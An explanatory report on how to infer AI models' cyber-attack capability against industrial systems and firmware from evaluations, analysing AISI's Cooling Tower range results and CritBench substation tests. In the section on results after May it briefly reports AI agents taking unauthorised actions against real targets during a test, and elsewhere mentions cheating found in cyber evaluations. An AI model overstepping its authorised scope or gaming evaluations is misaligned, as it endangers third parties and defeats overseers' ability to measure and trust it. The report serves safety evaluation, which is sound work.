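# Inferring AI Cyber Capability in Domains That Evaluations Never Tested

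## What a cyber evaluation tests and what its result can show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm. In cybersecurity, it usually tests whether the model can break into computer systems or help someone else do so. Developers run these evaluations before releasing a model, and governments have started running their own. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, studied more than 30 leading AI systems in about its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

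Most targets in these tests are mainstream software, meaning widely used operating systems, browsers, web applications and open-source projects, along with the office networks that run them. But people also worry about attacks on water pumps, power substations and the code inside routers and medical devices. If an evaluation includes no trials on some kind of target, that target is an untested domain, and anyone assessing the model has to infer what it could do there from results on other targets. The quality of that inference depends first on what the tests involve.

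### The main kinds of test

The easiest test to run is a set of questions. A model answers multiple-choice or open-ended questions about protocols, malware or cryptography, and a program usually marks the answers. Anyone can rerun the set on a new model, so it is useful for comparing models. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, lists two ways such tests go wrong: the model may have seen the questions during training, and scores may climb so high that they no longer separate a better model from a worse one. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) identifies a more basic problem: "Exploitation knowledge is not the same as being able to exploit." *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) likewise treats question sets as useful for tracking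 a model during development, but as weak evidence, on their own, that it has the skills of an advanced attacker.

A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security exercise in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, from a weakened system. Scoring is unambiguous because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. AISI grades its tasks by the experience a human would need to solve them. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. The Frontier Model Forum points out that these exercises give the model an explicit goal, while a real attacker works with much more ambiguity, and that solutions to public challenges may be in the model's training data.

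Other benchmarks use real programs instead of purpose-built puzzles. In CVE-Bench, as *PACEbench* (2025) describes it, an agent tries to exploit known real-world flaws in a controlled environment. CyberGym also uses real flaws, on a large scale. As of August 2026, the best published scores listed in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) were 93 on CVE-Bench and 83.6 on CyberGym, both from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A harder version of the task is to find a zero-day, a flaw that nobody has reported yet. Nearly every member of the Frontier Model Forum treats that ability as a marker of serious risk.

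A cyber range is the type of evaluation closest to an actual intrusion. The model must complete many linked steps in a simulated network. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the range was an easier target than many real networks.

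Doing well on one kind of test guarantees little about performance on another. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which models scored 70–89% on theoretical knowledge, 20–40% in multistep attack scenarios and 22% against robotic targets. Models improve quickly, so these scores are probably out of date. The drop between theoretical knowledge and robotic targets still matters, because the people who write release decisions often have plenty of evidence about what models know but little about how they perform against such targets.

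### Why firmware and industrial equipment get less testing

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor or run physical equipment, including industrial control systems. The US standards agency NIST compares it with office IT in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Mistakes in OT can hurt people or wreck machinery. A plant controller often can't be rebooted when something goes wrong, as an office server usually can, because the process it runs is continuous and operators have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. OT equipment typically stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT. Some of it runs proprietary operating systems and communication protocols, and a single vendor may be the only source of support.

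Firmware is software built into a device to run its hardware, such as the code in a router or a car's brake controller. It overlaps with OT because industrial controllers have firmware, but ordinary homes and offices also contain plenty of it. Manufacturers often keep the source code and detailed hardware manuals private, and the code may be hard to understand without the particular chip it runs on.

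Language models could perform worse on operational technology (OT) than on ordinary IT systems, partly because they learn largely from public text, which covers Linux and web servers far more than the inside of one company's motor drive. In *CritBench*, a set of tests on electrical substations, Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer (2026) describe a "semantic gap" between what models learn from the web and what industrial equipment demands. They also observe that mainstream tests often give verbose error messages when a model makes a mistake. The model can use these to correct itself, but many OT systems, according to NIST, have no error logging at all.

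The same features make tests expensive to build. An evaluator can copy a web application onto a server, run a hundred copies overnight and reset each one after every attempt. An industrial controller is physical hardware, so somebody has to buy it, connect it to something that behaves like a pump or a breaker, and check that it still works after an attempt goes wrong. Simulation avoids most of that work (Keppler and colleagues ran their substation devices as software), but someone who knows the equipment has to write the simulation and decide what counts as success, and fewer people can do this than can do the same for web security.

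Keppler and colleagues found that existing test frameworks overwhelmingly use IT targets. The Frontier Model Forum lists six skills that evaluations currently measure: reconnaissance, social engineering, malicious code, vulnerability discovery, tool use and network operations. None is specific to firmware or industrial control, and the entry on network operations concerns enterprise networks.

NIST notes that operational technology increasingly resembles IT, as plants replace proprietary technology with standard computers, operating systems and network protocols. Mainstream evaluation results should therefore still be informative about a plant to the extent that it is made of these standard parts. That extent will vary from plant to plant, and the results are probably less informative about a device whose software exists nowhere else.

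### What a success shows and what a failure shows

A success sets a lower bound on a model's capability. It shows that the model can finish that task and others like it, and no later discovery about the test conditions will change this unless it turns out that the model had memorised the answer. AISI drew a narrow but solid conclusion of this kind from The Last Ones when it wrote that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended enterprise systems on its own, once given network access.

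Failing a cyber evaluation does not establish an upper limit on a model's capability, because the result also depends on how the test is designed and run. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists the other factors: the procedure for eliciting the behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Changing any of these changes the score, even if the model stays the same. Kaur is writing about tests for harmful answers, but the point also applies to tests of hacking skill.

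Elicitation, the first item on that list, is the prompting, tools, computing effort and training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance they measured and what the same model could do with better elicitation. This gap can be sizeable. The Trends Report describes how AISI spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold, the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory and a working loop, and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Nobody could have worked out the size of that gap from the lower score alone. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers have no standard for elicitation, so a failure at one company may not mean the same thing as a failure at another.

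When a domain is untested or barely tested, the point where the model failed also matters. Suppose an evaluator sets out to build a range in which the model must cross an office network and then take control of a simulated pump. There are four possible results.

- The model takes control of the pump. It has succeeded in the domain, and there is now a floor under its industrial ability.
- The model reaches the pump's controller and gets no further. It has failed at the part specific to the domain. This is real evidence of weakness there, with this set-up.
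- The model gets stuck in the office network and never touches the controller. It has failed before reaching the industrial part. AISI's industrial range Cooling Tower gave this result in April 2026.
- The evaluator runs out of money and never builds the range. There was no attempt.

When a model gets stuck in the office network, the result is almost no evidence about whether it can control a pump, even though the scorecard shows a failed industrial test. Kaur's analysis explains that the strength of a failure as evidence depends on how much more often an incapable model would fail than a capable one. Suppose the office network stops the model nine times in ten, whatever its industrial skill. A model that could always control the pump would then fail 90% of the time, and one that never could would fail 100% of the time, so a single failure barely helps to distinguish them. If the office network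 stops every attempt, both models always fail and the result provides no information about pump control. Starting the model at the controller makes the same number of attempts much more informative about pump control, but doesn't test whether the model could have reached the controller.

### Zero successes in n attempts

Failures at the domain-specific part do count for something, and statisticians have a standard way to work out how much. Call the model's true success rate p. If the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a long run of failures implausible. The usual convention is to reject any p under which the run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the largest p that survives solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Rearranged, that is

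p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

and it is the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The formula is undefined at n = 0, but the step before it still applies. The chance of zero failures in zero attempts is 1 for any value of p, so the result rules out no value of p and the limit stays at 100%.

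A model that succeeds on one attempt in four would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. If the true success rate were at the 26% upper limit, an attacker who made ten more attempts of the same kind would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect, and warn against inferring that the drug is harmless. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives the shortcut 3/n for samples above 30. It also recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked for harm, which corresponds to elicitation in an AI evaluation.

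The limit holds only for tasks and set-ups like those the evaluator sampled. A thousand failures on web applications would lower the limit for similar web applications to 0.3% but leave the limit for firmware at 100%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* includes this restriction when it estimates that one model, with a stated computing budget, has an 80% success rate at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, "so long as they are similar to those in our ..."

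The other condition is independence, which published counts often don't meet. Ten attempts at one task mostly measure how hard that task is, so they are a poor substitute for one attempt at each of ten tasks. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared how three developers had reported results at or near zero. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's figure counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Google's Gemini report counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, with 5 to 30 attempts per task depending on its complexity. None of these numbers can be used directly as n in the formula. Some reports give 0% without a count, so no limit can be calculated from them.

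What a result can show also depends on how many attempts a model gets in real use and whether it keeps its progress after a failure. Evaluators sometimes split a long task into milestones and start the model from a prepared position at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a case with four milestones and ten failures at each. They calculate how many attempts a model could make in real use before evaluators could no longer claim, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing the whole task is at most 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the model never does better in real use than it did from the prepared positions, which the test can't check.

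### From a result to a decision

If a model has had no trials in a domain, any success rate there is possible, and only outside information can narrow the range. Most of that information concerns transfer, the degree to which skill in one domain carries over to another. If finding flaws in browsers and in firmware takes mostly the same skill, a strong browser result is good reason to expect a strong firmware result. It still wouldn't establish a minimum level of firmware capability, as an actual firmware success would. A weak browser result is less reliable evidence about firmware, because a model might do badly on browsers for reasons that have nothing to do with firmware.

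Developers need these judgements because their policies contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, two thresholds are common in cyber. A model reaches one if it substantially helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it carries out whole attacks by itself. Companies word their thresholds differently, which affects how much inference a decision needs. As of January 2026, one of Meta's thresholds concerned a well-protected corporate network, which an evaluator can imitate with a cyber range. Microsoft's "High" level covered destructive attacks "including on critical infrastructure", which includes a lot of equipment that few evaluators have. The Forum recommends basing decisions on the accumulated evidence from several evaluations, but concedes that nobody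 yet knows which combination is enough.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it has to show why several pieces of evidence together support that conclusion. Some safety cases rest on an inability argument, which is the argument that the model is too weak to cause the harm in question. This requires upper limits on what the model can do. In domains where an evaluator ran no trials, those limits have to come from an assumption about how capability transfers from the tested domains.

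## The UK AI Security Institute's industrial range, April to May 2026

In the spring of 2026, AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, its cyber range for operational technology. The earlier version never finished the range. A few weeks later, AISI reported that a newer version had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI had all written about failed industrial tests in April, so readers can compare the conclusions those statements supported with the later result.

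AISI had two ranges in this period. The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network, has about 20 machines on four subnets, and a model has to get from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system but also has sections of ordinary IT that the model must get through. Before testing Mythos Preview, AISI had run seven models on the two ranges, and none completed either.

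### Three accounts of failure in April

AISI gave Mythos Preview a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so the budget is a rough limit on computing effort. Within that budget, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed six fewer steps on average. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower in any attempt. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the IT sections.

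AISI did not publish the number of attempts on Cooling Tower. The Last Ones is not a reliable guide, because Mythos Preview had ten attempts there but several other models had only five at full budget. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reported 0 of 10 on Cooling Tower for every model except the newer Mythos Preview. The count of ten is second-hand, since it appears in neither of AISI's posts on the two versions of Mythos Preview.

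Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, appears to cover the same tests. A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its safety tests. According to the card, outside testers found that an "early snapshot" of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a corporate network range, but that it failed on another range that simulated an OT environment. Anthropic did not name the testers. They probably included AISI, although Anthropic estimated that the corporate range would take an expert over 10 hours and AISI estimated 20.

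Anthropic then called the results a lower bound, because the model was still making progress when it reached the token limit and would probably have got further with more tokens. That is hard to reconcile with its statement a few lines later that "the size of this improvement is bounded by" the model's failure to complete the industrial range within that limit. Anthropic left out the detail about the IT sections.

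OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, gives the least detailed account. AISI tested GPT-5.5 before release, again with 100 million tokens per range attempt. The model completed the 32-step corporate range in 1 of 10 attempts and could not solve a separate range simulating an industrial control system. OpenAI did not report how many attempts the model made on the industrial range or where it stopped.

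### The newer checkpoint in May

After its April post, AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. A checkpoint, which Anthropic calls a snapshot, is a version of a model saved at one point in its training. The newer checkpoint completed both ranges, including Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before.

| Model version | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
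| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | No completions | AISI, April |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 of 10 | No completions | OpenAI, April |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No completions | AISI, May |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | AISI, May |

GPT-5.5 has two rows because OpenAI and AISI published different counts for it. AISI did not explain the difference. It may have run a new set of ten attempts or used a different checkpoint, since OpenAI had supplied two, one with fewer refusals.

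AISI concluded from the Mythos Preview results that large jumps in capability can come from later versions of the same model, not only from new model releases. This complicates recording evaluation results by model name. For example, AISI's findings first indicated that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower and, a few weeks later, that it could.

Epoch AI identifies the stronger version as the one Anthropic gave to partners on 7 April under Project Glasswing, its programme for using the model in cyber defence. If that is right, then on the day Anthropic published a card describing a failure on an industrial range, partners already had the version that finished Cooling Tower. Anthropic did disclose that the testers had used an early snapshot, but readers had to notice that phrase and guess how much the model had improved since. In its first update on Glasswing, Anthropic cited AISI's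 finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both ranges, without mentioning that there were two checkpoints.

### What the April statements supported

AISI warned readers not to draw conclusions about industrial skill from a run that had stalled on ordinary IT. That warning has held up well, partly because it claimed so little that another failure would have fit it as well as the later success did. The May result doesn't show that the earlier checkpoint had industrial skill. That checkpoint may have had the skill but lacked a way to reach the equipment, or it may have been weak at both the industrial work and reaching the equipment. Starting it from the industrial part would have distinguished these possibilities, but AISI reported no such test.

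Anthropic's phrase "lower bound" was also sound, although the May result does not confirm Anthropic's reason for it. Anthropic expected more tokens to improve performance, but AISI's later success came from a different checkpoint, and AISI again described a budget of up to 100 million tokens.

The word "bounded" is harder to defend. It remains true in the narrow sense that an early snapshot, with that budget, did not improve enough to finish that range. But a reader deciding how worried to be about power stations would probably have read it more broadly, as a limit on what the new model could do to industrial equipment. The failure could not support that reading, because the model got stuck at a point that had little to do with industry and was still gaining from extra tokens when the attempt ended.

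Suppose an official had to decide in April whether to warn water plant operators about Mythos Preview. The official would have learned from AISI's post that the industrial question was still open. Anthropic's card, read alone, offered some reassurance, but the May result removed it within weeks.

OpenAI's one-sentence statement supported the fewest conclusions. A reader of the card could conclude only that GPT-5.5 had not yet completed such a range from end to end. The statement is equally consistent with a model that stalled in an office network and one that reached the controllers but lacked the knowledge to use them. GPT-5.5's failure still stood after May, and a stronger model's success on what was presumably the same range doesn't show where GPT-5.5 had stopped.

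### Why the result changed

The new checkpoint is the obvious explanation. AISI describes it as stronger, and Epoch AI's evidence from other tests supports this. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and found that the version partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, which fits their equal scores of 3 in 10 on The Last Ones. The index partly relies on AISI's work because it includes The Last Ones. It excludes the 3 in 10 result on Cooling Tower because Epoch needed the average number of steps completed, and AISI had published only how many attempts completed the whole range.

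Luck is the second candidate, and on Cooling Tower alone it is hard to dismiss. Suppose the two checkpoints were equally good and AISI made ten attempts with each. Three of the twenty attempts succeeded. If those three could have fallen anywhere among the twenty, the chance that all of them would fall in the second ten is

C(10,3) / C(20,3) = 120 / 1,140 ≈ 11%

where C(n,3) is the number of ways to pick three attempts out of n. With only five attempts in April, the same sum gives 120/455, or about 26%. The change on The Last Ones, from 3 to 6 in 10, is no more decisive: two equally good checkpoints would produce a split at least that lopsided, in the newer one's favour, about 18% of the time. Neither figure meets the usual 5% standard. Both ranges did move in the same direction, though, and so did Epoch's other benchmarks. Pure luck is therefore a poor explanation of the whole pattern, even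 if it helped to turn a low success rate on Cooling Tower into a published zero.

Even ten failures in a row would have been compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. The three successes in ten attempts in May are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, using a 95% interval, so the two ranges overlap from about 7% to 26%.

AISI reported the same limit of 100 million tokens in both posts, so a larger token budget probably didn't cause the change between April and May. The limit may still have contributed to the April failure, because the earlier checkpoint was still making progress on the ranges when its tokens ran out. With a larger budget it might have got through the IT sections, but AISI reported no such run.

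AISI did not report whether it changed the prompts, the scaffold or the range itself between the two Cooling Tower tests. There is no particular reason to suspect a change, but readers can't rule one out.

On balance the newer checkpoint is probably most of the answer. That leaves a more interesting question, which is what the newer checkpoint had got better at. It helps to treat Cooling Tower as two stages, with the IT sections first:

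P(finish the range) = P(reach the industrial part) × P(finish it, once there)

In April, too few attempts reached the industrial part for AISI to see any completions. In May, three of ten attempts completed the whole range, but AISI did not publish how many reached the industrial part. If all ten did, the model finished that part only 30% of the time, whereas if only three did, it finished it every time. The difference matters to a plant operator because in the second case the defence would depend mostly on keeping the model out of the control network.

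So the jump may or may not reflect greater industrial skill. The corporate range scores fit the idea that ordinary IT was the obstacle. Two model versions completed The Last Ones 3 times in 10 and never finished Cooling Tower, while the version that completed The Last Ones 6 times in 10 also finished Cooling Tower. But there were only three versions, and a model that had improved at everything would produce the same pattern.

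In July, AISI raised a further difficulty in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open-weight models with the best closed ones. When a model stalls on a range, its progress chart alone doesn't show whether it lacked the cyber skill for that step or lost track of a very long task. The newer checkpoint may just have been better at staying on task.

Running both checkpoints many more times would settle whether luck explains the difference between them. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, so fifty attempts would cost about $4,250, which is not much by a laboratory's standards. Mythos Preview may well cost more to run. AISI would also have to publish how far each attempt got to show which skill had improved.

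### What the success leaves open

The May result set the first lower bound on AI capability against industrial systems. A model working alone got from one end of a simulated OT environment to the other. How much this implies about real plants depends on the ways the range was easier than a plant.

Cooling Tower, like The Last Ones, has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. That may matter more in a plant than in an office, because a clumsy attempt on a real process can trip a safety system or alert an operator, and the attacker may not get more attempts. A 30% success rate over ten attempts without penalty is therefore hard to use as a basis for estimating the chance of success against a monitored site.

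AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, so Cooling Tower also did not test whether the model could break in. Some plants keep their control equipment well separated from internet-facing systems, and breaking in could be most of the work at those sites.

The range was also built to be solvable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists an "intentional attack path" among the differences between The Last Ones and real networks. Cooling Tower has such a path too, since AISI describes all its ranges as vulnerabilities arranged into a chain. A real site may have no complete chain, or several that nobody has noticed.

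Cooling Tower is one simulated plant, so ten attempts at it don't show how much results vary between plants. A waterworks with other equipment and protocols might be easier or much harder. The success is good evidence that such models can succeed against some industrial targets, but weak evidence about any particular site.

AISI did not describe how Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in its three successful runs, so the completions are uncertain evidence of industrial skill. A run that used a shortcut in the simulation would be weaker evidence than one that followed the intended path, but both count as completions. Nothing AISI published in May suggests that the model cheated on Cooling Tower, though in July AISI reported finding cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

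### Results after May

Other models quickly caught up on the corporate range, The Last Ones. UK AISI and CAISI reported in July that four publicly released closed models had completed it, with the best two succeeding in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The most capable US models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 17 steps and completed the range once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the strongest downloadable model a month earlier, averaged 11 steps.

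The two institutes gave no industrial result for Kimi K3. For GLM-5.2 and another downloadable model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI wrote that the pattern on The Last Ones was "broadly consistent" across its other ranges, but it did not name Cooling Tower or give counts. This is mild evidence that rankings carry over from a corporate network to other simulated networks. It hardly measures industrial ability, because models this far from finishing the corporate range might well stall on the ordinary IT in an industrial one.

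Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, includes a section on AISI's tests, and its summary places the model only modestly above Mythos Preview on tests of skills such as exploit development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, also covers AISI's range tests and rates that model's cyber capabilities below those of Mythos 5. Neither summary reports results on industrial targets separately. An overall ranking would have been a poor guide to industrial performance in April, when the early Mythos Preview had the best results on The Last Ones but never completed Cooling Tower.

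External testing became harder to arrange later in the year. During an AISI cyber test with internet access, AI agents, most of them running Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions against real targets. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. If AISI cannot test a model before release, the first public evidence of its capability against industrial targets would have to come from the developer or from tests after release.

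## Electrical substation tasks with and without specialised tools

AISI's Cooling Tower results did not show how a model would perform if it started with a connection to the industrial equipment, or how much its result depended on its tools. CritBench, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's set of substation tests, is much smaller but relevant to both questions. In April 2026, Keppler and colleagues published results for five models that began each live task with a network connection to simulated equipment. They tested every model with ordinary computer tools and also with tools made for substations.

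A substation changes the voltage of electricity and connects or disconnects power lines. In a digital substation, networked devices take the measurements and operate the circuit breakers. These devices exchange messages in formats that office networks don't use, so general cyber tests are weak evidence of how a model would handle them.

CritBench has 81 tasks. In 30 of them, the model reads configuration files from real hardware and answers questions about the substation they describe. Another 30 are questions about recorded network traffic. In the remaining 21, the live tasks, the model has to get information about a simulated device or change its state. A separate program tracks that state, so the evaluators didn't have to rely on the model's account of whether it had changed.

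In the plain set-up, the models worked almost entirely by typing commands into a shell, a computer's text interface. The other set-up added CritLayer, a collection of functions that handle the industrial protocols. The models could call a function and get a structured answer back instead of composing the protocol messages themselves.

| Model | Configuration files | Recorded traffic | Live equipment |
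|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7% → 94.7% | 85.0% → 93.3% | 60.1% → 98.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.5% → 96.9% | 90.0% → 86.7% | 25.5% → 82.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4% → 97.4% | 75.0% → 86.7% | 31.2% → 82.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% → 96.1% | 76.7% → 83.3% | 48.3% → 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7% → 79.1% | 23.3% → 33.3% | 39.9% → 57.2% |

Each cell shows the score without the specialised tools, then the score with them. Without the tools, four of the five models scored at least 75% on both kinds of file task. The tools made by far the biggest difference on the live tasks, where the five models' average score rose from 41% to 79%.

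### What the plain test would have implied about Qwen3.5

In the plain set-up, Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, reads substation files well but scores about a quarter of the marks on live equipment. It comes last of the five models on the live tasks, 14 points behind GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the test. An evaluator who had run only this set-up would probably have concluded that Qwen3.5 can handle the vocabulary of substations but can't operate one, and that even a very small model is better at it.

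That conclusion would have looked well supported, because the model started at the equipment and failed at the part specific to the domain, which is normally evidence of weakness. In April, by contrast, Mythos Preview stalled in an office network before reaching the equipment.

But with CritLayer, Qwen3.5 scored 82.4% on the same tasks, 25 points ahead of GPT-5 nano. The test without CritLayer had underestimated Qwen3.5 and ranked the two models incorrectly. Qwen3.5's elicitation gap on live equipment was at least 57 points, since better tools might have raised its score further.

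Running the plain test hundreds more times would have given a very precise estimate of how well Qwen3.5 operates a substation through a shell, but the evaluator wanted to measure something else.

Keppler and colleagues attribute the improvement to structured outputs and less guessing at commands. In their logs, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 also often repeated themselves in loops when a tool returned unfamiliar data or failed silently. Those two models gained the most from CritLayer on the live tasks. They probably lacked the ability to turn a sensible decision into a correctly formed message and to notice when the message had failed. This weakness is much narrower than being unable to operate the equipment, and third-party software can fix it.

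The results of one written exam would have been a poor basis for predicting the scores on the configuration files. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions from professional certifications. Many of the top models reached the usual pass mark of 80% on general OT concepts, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached it on a formal standard for industrial security. Someone with only those results might have expected models to struggle on tasks that needed specialised industrial knowledge. The exam covers a different standard from the one used in substations, so its results don't contradict CritBench.

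### Whether the score belongs to the model or to the system

Some of the credit for Qwen3.5's 82.4% belongs to the people who wrote the tools. CritLayer already encodes how to form a valid industrial message, arguably the hardest part of a live task. The Karlsruhe team also gave the model only a selection of tools suited to each type of task, and a short list of relevant tools hints at what to do. On this view, Qwen3.5's real ability is 25.5%, and the rest of its score comes from other people's engineering.

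This is partly right, but the 25.5% score doesn't measure the model alone either. It was obtained with a shell, which is also a tool, and without one a language model can't interact with a substation at all. The specialised tools weren't enough by themselves, because GPT-5 nano scored 57.2% with them and GPT-5.1 scored 98.1%. Every score in the table measures a combination of model and tools, and the two set-ups differ in how much of the work the tools did.

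Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, makes the same point about AI agents in general. Starace ran five models with three scaffolds on everyday assistant tasks, such as web research and reading files. Changing the scaffold changed one model's accuracy by up to 28 points, or 14 if attempts that hit a software fault count as failures. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results went against this. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of security agents, likewise concludes that memory, tool policies and the coordination of several agents can matter as much as the underlying model.

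In CritBench, the gain from specialised tools also shows no clear pattern across models. On the live tasks, the weakest model overall gained 17 points, while the strongest, GPT-5.1, gained 38 and was left with almost no room to improve. An evaluator therefore can't test models without specialised tools in a new domain and add a standard correction for the missing tools.

The combination of model and tools matters more for judging risk than the model alone, because attackers can choose their tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which calls for "connecting the model to whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance" and for matching the effort to the attackers' resources. The paper asks for more detail on what those resources are. This detail matters because three researchers published CritBench and its tools, so a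 state-backed group could presumably build something similar, while a lone novice probably couldn't. For a threshold about helping people with little expertise, the score without specialised tools may be a better guide to risk, at least until someone else's toolkit is easy to get.

Another reason to test with good tools is that later models may not need them. In 2025, Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers, with and without a toolkit called Incalmo. No model completed an attack from start to finish on any network without the toolkit, but with it, models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four. The researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, so the results are weaker evidence about real networks than they appear.

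By January 2026, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could succeed on a minority of the networks without the toolkit, according to an Anthropic post quoted in Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026). It succeeded in 2 of 5 trials on one range with ordinary tools, but Anthropic acknowledged that it still couldn't make meaningful progress on 5 of 9 ranges without Incalmo. Still, the 2025 scores with the toolkit partly previewed what a later model could do without it, and a team that had dismissed those scores as the result of the tools would have been less prepared.

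Weaknesses in the tools also don't strictly limit what the whole system can do. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes a defensive exercise at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) on a model of a water treatment plant. Using tools that PNNL had prepared, Claude Sonnet 4 reconstructed an attack in three hours, a task that PNNL estimated would otherwise take several weeks. When a prepared tool failed in one run, Claude switched to another known technique on its own. Anthropic reported no runs without the tools, so the exercise can't show how much of the speed came from them.

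### How far to trust the numbers

The averages in Keppler and colleagues' text don't match their table of results. The text gives an average success rate of 58.1% without CritLayer and 77.8% with it, but averaging the five models' combined scores from the table gives 65.3% and 83.4%. The improvement is 18 to 20 percentage points either way, so the main finding still holds.

Their headline scores for each model, which run from 43.3% for GPT-5 nano to 86.4% for GPT-5.1, match neither set-up. They do fit a mixture of the two. For Qwen3.5, the combined scores are 69.8% without the tools and 89.4% with them, and counting the plain score twice gives

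(2 × 69.8 + 89.4) / 3 = 76.3

against a published headline of 76.6%. The same sum comes within about 0.3 points of the published figure for all five models. Keppler and colleagues describe the headline scores as averages over three runs, so the likeliest explanation is two plain runs and one with CritLayer. The scores on recorded traffic point the same way. All five scores with CritLayer correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 30, while two of the plain scores, 85.0% and 75.0%, only work out of 60.

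Judging from rounded numbers, each model's live score with CritLayer appears to come from a single pass through 21 tasks. If so, the standard error of Qwen3.5's gain is about 13 points, assuming the tasks are independent and the model simply passes or fails each one. That is only roughly true, because some tasks give partial credit. Qwen3.5's gain of 57 points is still far more than luck would produce. GPT-5 nano's gain of 17 points on the live tasks is only slightly more than one standard error, so it could easily be luck.

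The paper concludes that performance degrades when models have to interact with live systems. This is true of four of the five models in the plain set-up. With CritLayer, however, GPT-5.1 did better on live equipment than on either kind of file, so a reader who skipped the table could make much the same mistake as the imaginary evaluator of Qwen3.5.

The live tasks are also short. The median run used between 17,400 and 57,400 tokens, depending on the model, and took about a minute or less. On Cooling Tower, a model could use up to 100 million tokens, and the size of that budget can affect whether a model fails. A high score on CritBench therefore suggests a model can do short pieces of industrial work once it has reached the equipment. It is weak evidence that the model could reach the equipment or carry out many such pieces in sequence.

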